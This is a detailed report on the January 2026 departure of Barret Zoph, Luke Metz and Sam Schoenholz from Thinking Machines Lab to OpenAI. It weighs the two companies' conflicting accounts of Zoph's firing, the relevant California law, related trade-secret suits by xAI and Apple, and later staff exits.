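# The January 2026 Return of Barret Zoph and Luke Metz from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI

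## The people, the two companies and the events of 12 to 15 January 2026

Barret Zoph and Luke Metz are artificial intelligence researchers who left OpenAI, co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati and others, and returned to OpenAI on 14 January 2026. A third researcher, Sam Schoenholz, returned with them. That afternoon Murati, the start-up's chief executive, announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer (CTO). About an hour later, OpenAI announced that it had hired all three. The two companies gave different accounts of how Zoph came to leave. Zoph moved to Google in August 2026.

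OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 and makes ChatGPT, is an established lab, one of the few large developers of leading AI models along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Thinking Machines Lab is one of what Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, call "neo labs". These are new, heavily funded companies that set out to build general AI models, often led by people from an established lab. Thinking Machines Lab is also loosely a spin-off, because former OpenAI employees founded it, though OpenAI does not own it. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz are boomerang hires, people who leave a company and later return to work there.

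OpenAI had raised $79 billion by January 2026, according to Veeravalli's company profile for Contrary Research, *Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). That is nearly forty times what Thinking Machines had raised.

### Thinking Machines Lab before January 2026

Murati was OpenAI's CTO until September 2024, when she resigned, in her words, to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". Zoph left the same day. By October, Murati was in talks to raise more than $100 million. Veeravalli writes that people close to her described no clear product vision at that stage, but that she was plainly recruiting, especially from OpenAI. One former OpenAI employee explained the attraction by saying that people at OpenAI who liked research had to work on products instead.

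She introduced the company on 18 February 2025. In its founding statement, Thinking Machines Lab complained that a few top labs held most of the knowledge about training advanced systems, and that people found those systems hard to adapt to their own needs. It promised to publish papers and code often, build frontier models, and develop research and products side by side.

Six people hold the title of co-founder. The list in Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines*, a page from one of the company's investors, runs as follows:

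- Mira Murati, chief executive
- John Schulman, chief scientist, who had also co-founded OpenAI and came by way of five months at Anthropic
- Barret Zoph, CTO
- Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI vice-president who had worked on safety
- Andrew Tulloch
- Luke Metz

Veeravalli names the same six co-founders and adds that all of them had worked at OpenAI. Neither list includes Schoenholz, who belonged to the founding team, the wider group of first researchers and engineers. So two co-founders left for OpenAI that week, not three as some accounts say. The company had lost three of its six co-founders by then, but the third was Tulloch, who had gone to Meta in October 2025.

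Roughly two-thirds of Thinking Machines Lab's first staff appear to have come from OpenAI. Reuters reported that share of about 30 people in a story that Business Standard ran as *Ex-OpenAI tech chief launches AI startup, hires staff from ChatGPT maker*. Veeravalli gives 20 of roughly 30, which is the same proportion and may not be an independent count. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, found "at least seven" among the 29 people the company announced. That figure is a minimum, consistent with the higher estimate, and it matches the number of former OpenAI people she mentions by name, including Schulman and Zoph.

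Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025 in a seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares to investors. Kahn and Goldman describe it as the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led it, and Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and Accel took part. (Kahn and Goldman date the round to July, while Veeravalli gives June in one passage and July in another.) The round valued the company at about $12 billion post-money (including the new cash), or about $10 billion pre-money (before the investment), so the new investors together got roughly a sixth of the shares.

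The start-up had no product to justify that price. During the summer, Murati cautioned her staff in a Slack message that it had not yet built one, according to two people who saw the message and spoke to Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news outlet. Investors had bought a stake in a group of people and their plans, which exposed them to key-person risk, the danger that a company loses value when particular people leave. Start-ups try to limit this risk through vesting, which lets employees earn their shares gradually as they stay.

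### Post-training and Tinker

Zoph specialised in post-training, and Thinking Machines Lab's first product was a tool for it. Post-training is the further training that makes a large language model follow instructions and carry out tasks. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. At that stage it can continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

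It usually has at least two steps. Researchers first train the model on examples of good answers. In the second step, called reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers and researchers score each one, either with a second model that has learned human preferences or with an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step can go wrong in many ways. For example, if the scoring favours long or flattering answers, the model learns to produce them.

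Few people have led post-training on a major model, mostly because there have been few places to learn it. The general methods are published, but the many small decisions behind a product like ChatGPT largely are not. Finding out which of those decisions fail takes a very large model and a great deal of compute, the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run it. Only a handful of companies have had both for long. Nobody publishes a count of experienced post-training leaders, so their scarcity is an inference, but it is consistent with the start-up's own complaint that knowledge is concentrated in top labs.

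The company launched Tinker on 1 October 2025, opening part of that work to outsiders. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data for a particular use. It works on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025) reported that Tinker supported more than half a dozen of these models at launch. The largest that the company named in its announcement was Qwen-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

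A customer writes the training procedure in Python on an ordinary computer and keeps control of the data and the algorithm. Thinking Machines Lab runs the job on its own machines and handles scheduling and hardware failures. The customer builds the procedure from a few basic commands, which can be combined to express most common post-training methods. For example, forward_backward runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates how each trainable parameter should change, and sample has the model generate text. The customer can switch from a small model to a large one by changing one line of code.

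Tinker keeps costs down with a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of parameters, full fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can instead train two 4,096 by 16 tables, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Because the original model stays the same for everyone, several customers' training runs can share one pool of chips.

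Tinker's first users were research groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Veeravalli, the Stanford group raised a model's accuracy on chemistry reasoning problems from 15% to 50%. Tinker opened as a free private beta with a waiting list, and the company planned to introduce usage-based pricing in the following weeks. It was still the only product the company had released at the time of the January events.

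### The three researchers

Zoph studied at the University of Southern California and worked in the natural language group of its Information Sciences Institute. He joined Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, in 2016 and OpenAI in August 2022, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), a Chinese news report on his later move to Google. eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* also says he spent six years at Google as a research scientist. At OpenAI he worked on ChatGPT, ran the post-training team day to day and rose to vice-president of research. The Chinese report mistakenly says he left Google, rather than OpenAI, in September 2024. When Google rehired him in August 2026, its spokesman highlighted his experience in reinforcement learning and post-training.

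Metz also came to OpenAI from Google Brain. He spent several years at OpenAI as a research scientist and, according to Veeravalli, worked on large-scale training infrastructure and the systems for evaluating models. His only executive title at Thinking Machines was co-founder.

Schoenholz is the least documented of the three. He too had worked at Google Brain and then OpenAI before joining the start-up's founding team as a researcher, and news reports in January 2026 rarely included more about him.

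### From Monday to Thursday

On Monday 12 January, Zoph told Murati that he was considering leaving, according to a memo Fidji Simo sent to OpenAI staff two days later. Simo is OpenAI's CEO of Applications and is in charge of its products. Bloomberg and Wired both reported the memo.

In Veeravalli's fuller account, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz met Murati together that week, told her they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that she give Zoph the final say on technical decisions. She replied that she was unhappy with his recent productivity. *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* (2026) also places the men's approach to Murati two days before the firing, and reports that they had urged her to strike a deal. Meta had discussed buying Thinking Machines, and Murati had grown closer to the chief executive of Anthropic, but no deal followed.

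These versions are compatible, since Zoph could have raised the possibility of leaving in the same meeting, but they are not equally direct. Simo presumably got hers from Zoph, and she was explaining a hire to her own staff. When Kahn and Goldman asked for comment that week, Zoph, OpenAI and Thinking Machines either did not respond or declined to comment on the record.

On Wednesday 14 January Murati called an all-hands meeting and announced that she had fired Zoph, for reasons the two companies dispute. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz wrote in separate posts on the company's Slack that they were quitting. The details of the meeting come from a single unnamed person familiar with the matter, cited by Erin Woo and Palazzolo of The Information. The Decoder, retelling their report, added that the resignations surprised Murati. OpenAI corroborated the resignations the same day by confirming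 that it had hired both men.

Murati publicly announced Zoph's departure at 4:13 pm in a post on X. "We have parted ways with Barret," she wrote, as quoted in TechCrunch's *Mira Murati’s startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders*. She named Soumith Chintala, who already worked at the company, as the new CTO and praised him. She did not write that she had fired Zoph, and she mentioned neither Metz nor Schoenholz, although some retellings say she announced all three departures.

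Simo posted at 5:11 pm, 58 minutes later. She wrote that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz and that the move had "been in the works for several weeks".

Both times come from Veeravalli, who gives no time zone, but they are almost certainly Pacific. Bloomberg's story on the two posts, which ran as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026), is timestamped 1:32 am UTC on 15 January. That was 5:32 pm on Wednesday in San Francisco, 21 minutes after Simo's post if the times are Pacific. If they were Eastern, Bloomberg would have taken more than three hours to publish a few paragraphs about two public posts, which is unlikely for a financial news wire. The time difference also explains why some reports are dated 15 January.

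Simo also said that Zoph would report to her, and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph. Kahn and Goldman noted that this arrangement did not include Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were all going to the product side of OpenAI. According to one former employee, the company had lost researchers to Murati in 2024 because it pushed them towards products.

Reports emerged on Thursday 15 January that at least two more researchers were leaving Thinking Machines: Lia Guy, who was going to OpenAI, and Ian O'Connell. That made five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI, from a company of roughly 100 people. Of the six co-founders, Murati, Schulman and Weng remained. *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* reported that about nine other employees had already joined OpenAI or had offers from it.

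## Two accounts of why Zoph was fired

Murati's public post gave no reason for Zoph's departure. Almost everything public about the company's reasons comes from unnamed people, most of whom described what she told her staff. According to these people, Murati had lost trust in Zoph after misconduct in 2025, was unhappy with his work and objected to his talks with competitors. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, reproduced in The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired …*, Zoph said that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company" and never gave him performance or conduct as the reason.

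There was still no version that everyone accepted in August, when *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, counted at least four accounts that did not fully fit together.

### "Unethical conduct"

Kylie Robison, a technology reporter, put this phrase into circulation on 14 January, when she posted on X that Thinking Machines had terminated its CTO "due to unethical conduct". In the post, which Gairola (2026) reprints in *Barret Zoph Reportedly Fired From Thinking Machines By Mira Murati*, she credited that reason to two unnamed sources. She added that Murati had announced the news at an all-hands meeting, but did not write that Murati had used the phrase. Kahn and Goldman credit what appears to be the same report to Core Memory, a tech publication, but in their version Murati herself gave staff that reason.

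One person with knowledge of the situation told The Information that Murati had told staff the company fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". This person may also have been one of Robison's two sources, so the phrase has two or three sources, all unnamed. None of these reports described the conduct.

Zoph told the Journal that Thinking Machines had never cited "any unethical conduct on my part" as the reason for firing him, and that "any suggestion otherwise is false and defamatory".

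Read literally, this denial covers what the company told Zoph but not what Murati told everyone else. She could have given her staff a reason without giving him one, since California law generally lets employers dismiss people without explanation. But "any suggestion otherwise" could also be a broader denial of the misconduct itself, and Zoph may well have meant it that way.

OpenAI took Zoph's side the same day, in a staff memo from Simo that described his Monday conversation with Murati. Simo acknowledged that employees might have seen claims from sources that Thinking Machines had fired Zoph for "unethical reasons". "We do not share these concerns," she wrote, in a passage that Kahn and Goldman quote from Bloomberg's report. The memo has a named author, unlike most of Thinking Machines' account, but it was an internal document that reached the public through the press. Both companies declined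 to comment for WIRED's *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*.

Simo's sentence carries some weight because, by her own account, OpenAI had been working on the hires for several weeks, so it had time to ask questions about Zoph. It also put him in charge of Metz and Schoenholz, which it would have had reason to avoid if it believed he had behaved badly. But Simo was defending a hire she had announced the same day. In the quoted passages, she did not deny any particular event or explain what OpenAI had checked or what it knew about the allegation.

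### The 2025 relationship and the loss of trust

The fullest version of the company's case came from an anonymous source with direct knowledge who spoke to WIRED. The source said the leaders of Thinking Machines believed that Zoph had engaged in serious misconduct in 2025. According to the source, the incident broke Murati's trust in him and disrupted their working relationship. She fired him in January over problems that the company claimed arose after the incident.

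Zoph did not respond to several requests for comment from WIRED. In his statement to the Journal, he addressed the allegation only in general terms, denying that the company ever cited unethical conduct to him.

According to a later, more specific WIRED report, which 机器之心 summarises, managers at Thinking Machines had spoken to Zoph in the summer of 2025 about his relationship with a colleague. WIRED inferred that this relationship was probably the alleged misconduct, but the company did not make that link on the record.

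The Journal's unnamed sources also said that Murati learned that summer of a relationship between Zoph and a colleague, according to The Independent. They said that Zoph was not the colleague's manager, and that he first denied the relationship but later confirmed it. If they are right, his initial denial may explain why the company's side talks about trust as well as conduct. Zoph's quoted statement does not mention the relationship, and The Independent does not mention any company rule that it broke.

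Murati learned of the relationship in the summer, but Zoph remained CTO until he was fired roughly six months later, in January. This delay helps his account, because she could have fired him in the summer if she had considered the relationship sufficient grounds. WIRED reported that the co-founders' working relationship broke down over the months after the summer conversation, and that Zoph began talking to other companies. That would explain the delay, but the company's case would then depend mostly on what happened in the autumn and winter.

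### Performance and Zoph's changed role

Woo and Palazzolo's source, also unnamed, told The Information that Murati said at the all-hands meeting that she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors. This account did not mention unethical conduct. Palazzolo had also written the newsletter item that did mention it, so the same reporter relayed two versions of what Murati told her staff.

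Both versions may be partly right. According to The Independent's summary of the Journal's reporting, Murati told employees in an internal statement that there were issues with Zoph's performance and conduct. One source could easily have passed on only the performance issues and another only the conduct issues.

Zoph denied the performance claim and the conduct claim in the same sentence. The Independent quotes him as saying that Thinking Machines never cited performance to him as the reason for his termination. The newspaper also paraphrases him more broadly, as saying that the company never cited performance issues to him at all.

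The broader version conflicts with the Journal's report that, at a meeting two days before the firing, Murati asked Zoph why he had not been doing his job in recent months. The quoted version is consistent with that report, because Murati could have complained about his work at the meeting and then fired him without citing it.

If the Journal's account of that meeting is accurate, Murati did not invent the complaint after Zoph had gone to OpenAI. The account is weaker evidence that she had long held that view, because Simo says Zoph warned that same Monday that he might leave. The only evidence for the earlier period comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, who said Murati had raised concerns about his productivity over several months.

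The same sources said that Zoph took a break from work after the relationship came to light and returned in July as a technical contributor with fewer responsibilities. A technical contributor mainly does technical work directly rather than managing other people. Zoph was still CTO in title but had less authority, and according to the company, this was part of the decline.

Zoph gave the Journal a more ordinary explanation on the record. He said that managers commonly go back to individual technical work, and that he had done so for two months and taken part in several projects. He said he had also taken time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family.

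If that is correct, some of what colleagues may have seen as Zoph not doing his job was family leave, which tells us very little about his performance. But his explanation does not obviously cover the whole period. Two months from July would end in about September, and the winter absence presumably began no earlier than December. The Independent does not report what he said about October and November, the two months after Tinker's launch, perhaps only because it shortened his answer.

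### Talks with competitors and confidential information

The company's claim that Zoph was speaking with competitors is its best-supported complaint, because OpenAI largely confirmed it. Simo said OpenAI had spent weeks arranging the hires. Zoph was still CTO of Thinking Machines during that time, so he was almost certainly in contact with OpenAI while he held the job. According to 机器之心, WIRED also reported that he had contacts with Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's group for advanced AI.

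In his quoted statement, Zoph does not deny any of these conversations. He says the company learned he was leaving and fired him for that reason, or at least in response. Talking to another employer is not in itself misconduct, but a chief technology officer knows more than almost anyone about a company's plans, so it is easy to see why Murati would object to weeks of talks with her largest rival.

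The allegation that he passed on confidential information is much more serious, but there is much less evidence for it. It first came from one unnamed source close to Thinking Machines, who told WIRED that Zoph had been accused of sharing such information with competitors. 机器之心 notes that WIRED could not confirm this with Zoph. In its follow-up, WIRED reported more cautiously that the company had raised concerns internally about whether he had shared confidential information. The article does not identify any shared document or recipient.

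Zoph did not reply to WIRED on this point either. His statement to the Journal does not specifically mention confidential information, but he says Thinking Machines never cited unethical conduct to him, and leaking such information would surely count as that. Simo told OpenAI's staff that OpenAI did not share the concerns about Zoph's ethics. She does not address confidential information in the passages reported by WIRED or by Kahn and Goldman.

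According to WIRED, Thinking Machines raised this concern around the time it learned that Zoph was returning to OpenAI. The timing alone is consistent with two explanations. Many companies check what a senior employee had access to and might have taken when that person leaves for a direct competitor, and they have less reason to check before they know where the person is going. Less charitably, Thinking Machines may have been looking for something to hold against the CTO it had just lost to OpenAI.

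### What Murati knew when she fired him

The company's strongest claim about timing is that Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told WIRED this. If it is true, she did not fire him in retaliation for joining OpenAI in particular. She no longer trusted her co-founder and had criticised his work to his face, and he had just asked for more power over technical decisions. She could have fired him for those reasons without knowing he had another job waiting.

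Zoph claims that the company already knew he was leaving when it fired him. Simo's memo partly supports him, since she wrote that he had told Murati on Monday that he was considering it. On this account, the timing suggests that he was fired because he might leave. The company had kept him as CTO for half a year after the events that supposedly destroyed its trust in him, then fired him within two days of hearing that he might go. By the evening of the firing, anonymous sources were alleging unethical conduct to reporters, which he says the company had never cited to him.

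The two claims don't directly contradict each other, because WIRED's source was talking about where Zoph was going and Zoph was talking about his intention to leave. Simo's memo doesn't fully support Zoph's wording, because "considering leaving" is weaker than his claim that the company had learned he "would be" leaving.

### How the allegations changed in later reports

A new quotation appeared in August 2026, when Google hired Zoph. According to *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (Drecksler, 2026), Murati had told staff in January that Zoph had "a history of performance, conduct and trust issues". Drecksler gives no source for the quotation.

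They most likely come from the internal statement in the Journal's January report. The Independent's paraphrase of that statement has the same speaker, the same audience and two of the same three complaints, but it does not include "trust", so the origin is not confirmed. If accurate, the wording is the closest thing to a direct quotation from Murati about her reasons. "A history" would also mean that she was telling staff about a long-running problem, not only about the events of that week.

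Drecksler also gives a stronger version of Zoph's side, in which Zoph says that Murati acted only after he had given notice that he was leaving for another job. His quoted statement in January did not mention formal notice or another job.

When Zoph left OpenAI in June, Field (2026), in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, wrote that he had left Thinking Machines "after reports of alleged misconduct involving an undisclosed relationship with a colleague". Robison's post, the first public report of misconduct, also broke the news that the company had fired him, and the reports about a relationship came later. Field's wording could therefore lead readers to think that press reports had pushed him out. Zoph did not immediately respond to Field's request for comment.

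## What the public record can settle about the firing

Much of what the two sides say can be true at once. Nobody disputes that Murati fired Zoph on Wednesday 14 January, or that OpenAI was arranging to hire him before then. The two sides disagree about what she knew when she fired him and whether he had done anything worse than look for another job. The emails and files that would answer most of these questions probably still exist, but no court has ordered anyone to produce them.

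### Leaving, or leaving for OpenAI

Simo's memo is the best evidence of what Zoph told Murati on Monday. Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, saw the memo himself, and his *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people* quotes the same words as Bloomberg, that Zoph was "considering leaving". The memo's wording is therefore secure, though its account of the conversation is probably second-hand.

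Nothing in the published passages contradicts WIRED's source, who said that Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was joining OpenAI. But that claim is harder to reconcile with The Information's report that Murati gave talks with competitors as a reason for the firing. She could hardly have said so on Wednesday without at least suspecting that Zoph was talking to one. She may have meant Meta, where WIRED reported that he also had contacts, or she may have known about talks with OpenAI but not that they had led to a job. In either case, WIRED's source can be right only in the narrow sense that Murati did not know Zoph had settled on OpenAI, though she knew or suspected that he was talking to a competitor.

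The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports that Murati was surprised when Metz and Schoenholz resigned. Her surprise gives this narrow version some support, because she would have had less reason for it if she had known that OpenAI was about to hire all three men. But the evidence is thin and probably comes from the same unnamed person who described the rest of the meeting.

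So Murati most likely knew on Wednesday that Zoph was talking to rivals and might leave, but not that he had a job at OpenAI. This is closer to Zoph's account of the timing than to the company's, because it makes his possible departure at least part of the reason for the firing, though not necessarily the main one.

Knowing when Zoph accepted OpenAI's offer would help a great deal, as would seeing any messages he sent Murati between Monday and Wednesday. If he had accepted before Monday, "considering leaving" greatly understated his plans, and Murati would have had better grounds for distrusting him.

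### Who moved first

Simo wrote in a public post, quoted by Bloomberg Law, that the hires followed "several weeks" of work. This rules out the possibility that Murati unexpectedly fired her CTO and OpenAI then quickly hired him. But Simo did not say who started the work.

The talks may have begun much earlier. Zoph had been talking since October to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about returning, according to the New York Times report reprinted in part as *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*. Even October 31 was more than ten weeks before the firing. "Several weeks" suggests a shorter period, although Simo may have been counting only from when OpenAI began preparing offers. She was also writing about three people, while the October date applies only to Zoph.

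Neither source settles whether Zoph or Altman made the first approach. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo saw a chance to hobble the start-up's fundraising. That would make OpenAI the more active side, but the researcher was offering a theory about Simo's motive and did not describe how the talks began.

The October date matters more for judging the firing than who called first. If the date is right, the talks Murati complained about had gone on for over two months. Zoph's messages with Altman would show when the talks began and who started them, and OpenAI's recruiting records would show when Metz and Schoenholz became involved.

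### The six months before the firing

The long gap between the summer of 2025 and the firing weakens the case that Zoph was fired for the relationship itself more than the case that he was fired over a slow loss of trust. If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right that Zoph had a smaller role from July, the company did not simply ignore the matter. Reducing an executive's role and then firing him half a year later is a fairly ordinary sequence.

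Murati also had a reason to wait. By late 2025 she was seeking new money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and losing the CTO then would have hurt that effort. Once Zoph told her he might leave anyway, she had much less reason to keep him. This is an inference, but it would explain how she could have distrusted him for months yet fired him within two days of hearing that he might leave, and it would make both sides' accounts partly right.

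The slow-loss explanation fits almost any six months in which two people worked together badly, so only dated documents could test it. Notes from the summer conversation and written reviews from the autumn would help, but a message to the board or a lawyer about removing Zoph, sent before 12 January, would help most. Murati's account becomes much stronger if she was planning his removal in December, and Zoph's does if the first such message dates from that Monday evening.

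Zoph could obtain some of this himself, because California gives former employees the right to a copy of their personnel records about their performance. Neither he nor Thinking Machines Lab has published any such records.

### What California law allows

Thinking Machines has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California law very probably governs Zoph's employment. Section 2922 of the state's Labor Code makes employment at will the default, meaning that either side can end a job with no fixed term at any time. Under that rule, Murati needed no reason to fire Zoph, as long as she did not have an illegal one, such as discrimination. Employers must give written notice of a dismissal but need not explain it, so if Zoph is right that he was given no reason, that reveals little about her motives.

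The reason for the firing could matter financially, because founders' share agreements often treat a dismissal "for cause" differently from other departures. Each agreement has its own definition of "for cause", and the terms of Zoph's agreement are not public.

California law also made it easy for Zoph to join a competitor. In most of the United States, a company can ask senior staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all such agreements, and the main exceptions are for people who sell their share of a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to exempt restrictions just because they were narrow. Thinking Machines therefore had almost no way to stop Zoph from joining OpenAI on the afternoon it fired him.

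This freedom is much wider after a job ends than during it. An employee can look for another job while still employed, but an executive who works for a competitor's benefit before leaving can breach a duty of loyalty. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the same court ruled against a company president who had secretly helped a rival recruit his colleagues while he still ran the company. It would therefore matter legally whether OpenAI approached Metz and Schoenholz itself or went through Zoph. That isn't clear from any public account, and Thinking Machines has not publicly accused Zoph of recruiting them.

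The duty to protect trade secrets continues after the job ends. To win a claim under California law or the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company has to identify specific information that is valuable because others do not know it. It must also show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. To win against the new employer, it generally also needs evidence that the employer knew, or should have known, about the wrongdoing.

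California courts have rejected the argument that someone who knows a company's secrets and takes a similar job at a rival will inevitably use them. Zoph could take his skill in reinforcement learning to OpenAI, for example, but not a file of Thinking Machines' unpublished training results.

### The confidentiality allegation

There is no public evidence that Zoph took or passed on such a file. The allegation still rests on WIRED's unnamed source and WIRED's more cautious follow-up, but other outlets stated it more firmly when they repeated it. Heath's newsletter includes sharing confidential information in the misconduct that WIRED reported, without mentioning that it was an accusation. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* describes the source as claiming outright that Zoph passed information to competitors, and adds the website's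 own guess that OpenAI would be "the obvious candidate" for the recipient. Neither outlet cites a second source.

Thinking Machines probably has the most useful evidence already. Its systems should show what Zoph opened, copied or sent in his last weeks there. Copies of his personal devices and his messages to OpenAI would show whether anything reached a competitor.

### What happened when xAI and Apple sued

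xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a broader accusation to court and lost. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. All that xAI had pointed to, she wrote in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), was "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time". It had alleged no facts to suggest that OpenAI induced them to steal anything, or that they used stolen secrets once they arrived, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026).

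xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her view that it should have looked into the facts before suing. On 15 June she dismissed the case again, this time without letting xAI amend its complaint. By then the argument centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to divulge information about its chatbot, Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes the ruling. Lin also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

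Thinking Machines would face the same problem if it sued OpenAI using only public information. Four employees left for one competitor in a week, and one of them knew the company's plans in detail, but Lin had dismissed a complaint that involved twice as many people.

Apple has got further, having sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan, who had spent 24 years at Apple. The suit, filed on 10 July 2026, alleges what Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* calls a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware. Apple alleges specific conduct, for example that the two men used inside knowledge when interviewing Apple staff for jobs and taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny as they left, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets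 Suit* (2026). OpenAI has responded that it is not aware of any evidence that the complaint has merit, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

On 13 October Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request for early access to evidence, including sworn interviews with three people. OpenAI also agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). Claims Journal reported on 15 October that Davila had said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction barring use of the information (*Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). By 28 October he had ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its employees' devices and its recruiting (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet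 more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026).

None of this establishes that OpenAI stole anything. OpenAI has also told the court that one of its former employees took files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and it may bring counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

Apple is getting recruiting records, copies of devices and sworn interviews because it sued with specific allegations. Resolving most of the dispute over Zoph would take the same kinds of evidence.

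### No public lawsuit over Zoph

No lawsuit among Thinking Machines, Zoph and OpenAI over the episode had become public by early December 2026, and none of them had announced a settlement. They could have settled privately or gone to arbitration, which usually leaves no public record.

The lack of a lawsuit counts slightly against the confidentiality allegation. If Thinking Machines had proof that its CTO had sent secrets to OpenAI, it would have had a strong reason to sue quickly. It also had someone to advise it, because Lauren Escher Lennon, formerly the top lawyer at Scale AI, started in January as its first head of legal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Murati's AI Startup Thinking Machines Taps Its First Legal Head* (2026). But a lawsuit would have kept the story in the news while Murati was trying to raise money, and it would have let OpenAI's lawyers demand her company's internal messages.

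Zoph had similar reasons for caution. He said it was defamatory to suggest that the company had cited misconduct to him, but a defamation suit would have opened his own messages and conduct to examination.

Both sides still have time to sue. California generally allows one year to sue for defamation, so Zoph has until mid-January 2027 to sue over the first reports. A company has three years to bring a trade-secret claim, starting when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it. If Thinking Machines first had grounds for suspicion in January 2026, it could sue until about January 2029.

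## Why staff left: pay, compute, product direction or recruitment tactics

Murati fired only Zoph. The other known departures from Thinking Machines Lab appear to have been resignations, which began three months before the firing and continued for at least six months after it. Reporters and former colleagues have offered five main explanations: better pay elsewhere, too little compute, disagreement over what to build, loyalty to Zoph, and an attempt by OpenAI to damage the company's fundraising. The evidence is strongest for pay, but pay does not by itself explain why staff turned down huge offers in August 2025 but began accepting them a few months later.

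### Who left and where they went

News reports name eight people besides Zoph who left between October 2025 and July 2026. *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the March departures below, and *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) gives the date for Weng.

| Person | Role | Left | Went to |
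|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | October 2025 | Meta |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | 14 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Sam Schoenholz | Founding team | 14 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Lia Guy | Researcher | Reported 15 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Ian O'Connell | Researcher | Reported 15 January 2026 | Not reported |
| Joshua Gross | Founding team | March 2026 | Meta |
| Devendra Chaplot | Founding team | March 2026 | xAI |
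| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | 28 July 2026 | OpenAI |

The list is incomplete. *Meta has now poached five founding members from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (Drecksler, 2026) mentions an unnamed "top cybersecurity employee" who had gone to OpenAI by mid-April. By May, Business Insider had counted about 13 departures from the founding team, according to The American Bazaar. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI (including Zoph) and one to xAI.

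In April, The Next Web had counted only nine: five at Meta, three at OpenAI and one at xAI. More people may have left in between, or Business Insider may have used a wider definition of the founding team. Neither count comes with a full list of names. The founding team had about 30 people, so even 13 is less than half, and The Next Web's statement that the company had lost "the majority of the team it was built around" is too strong.

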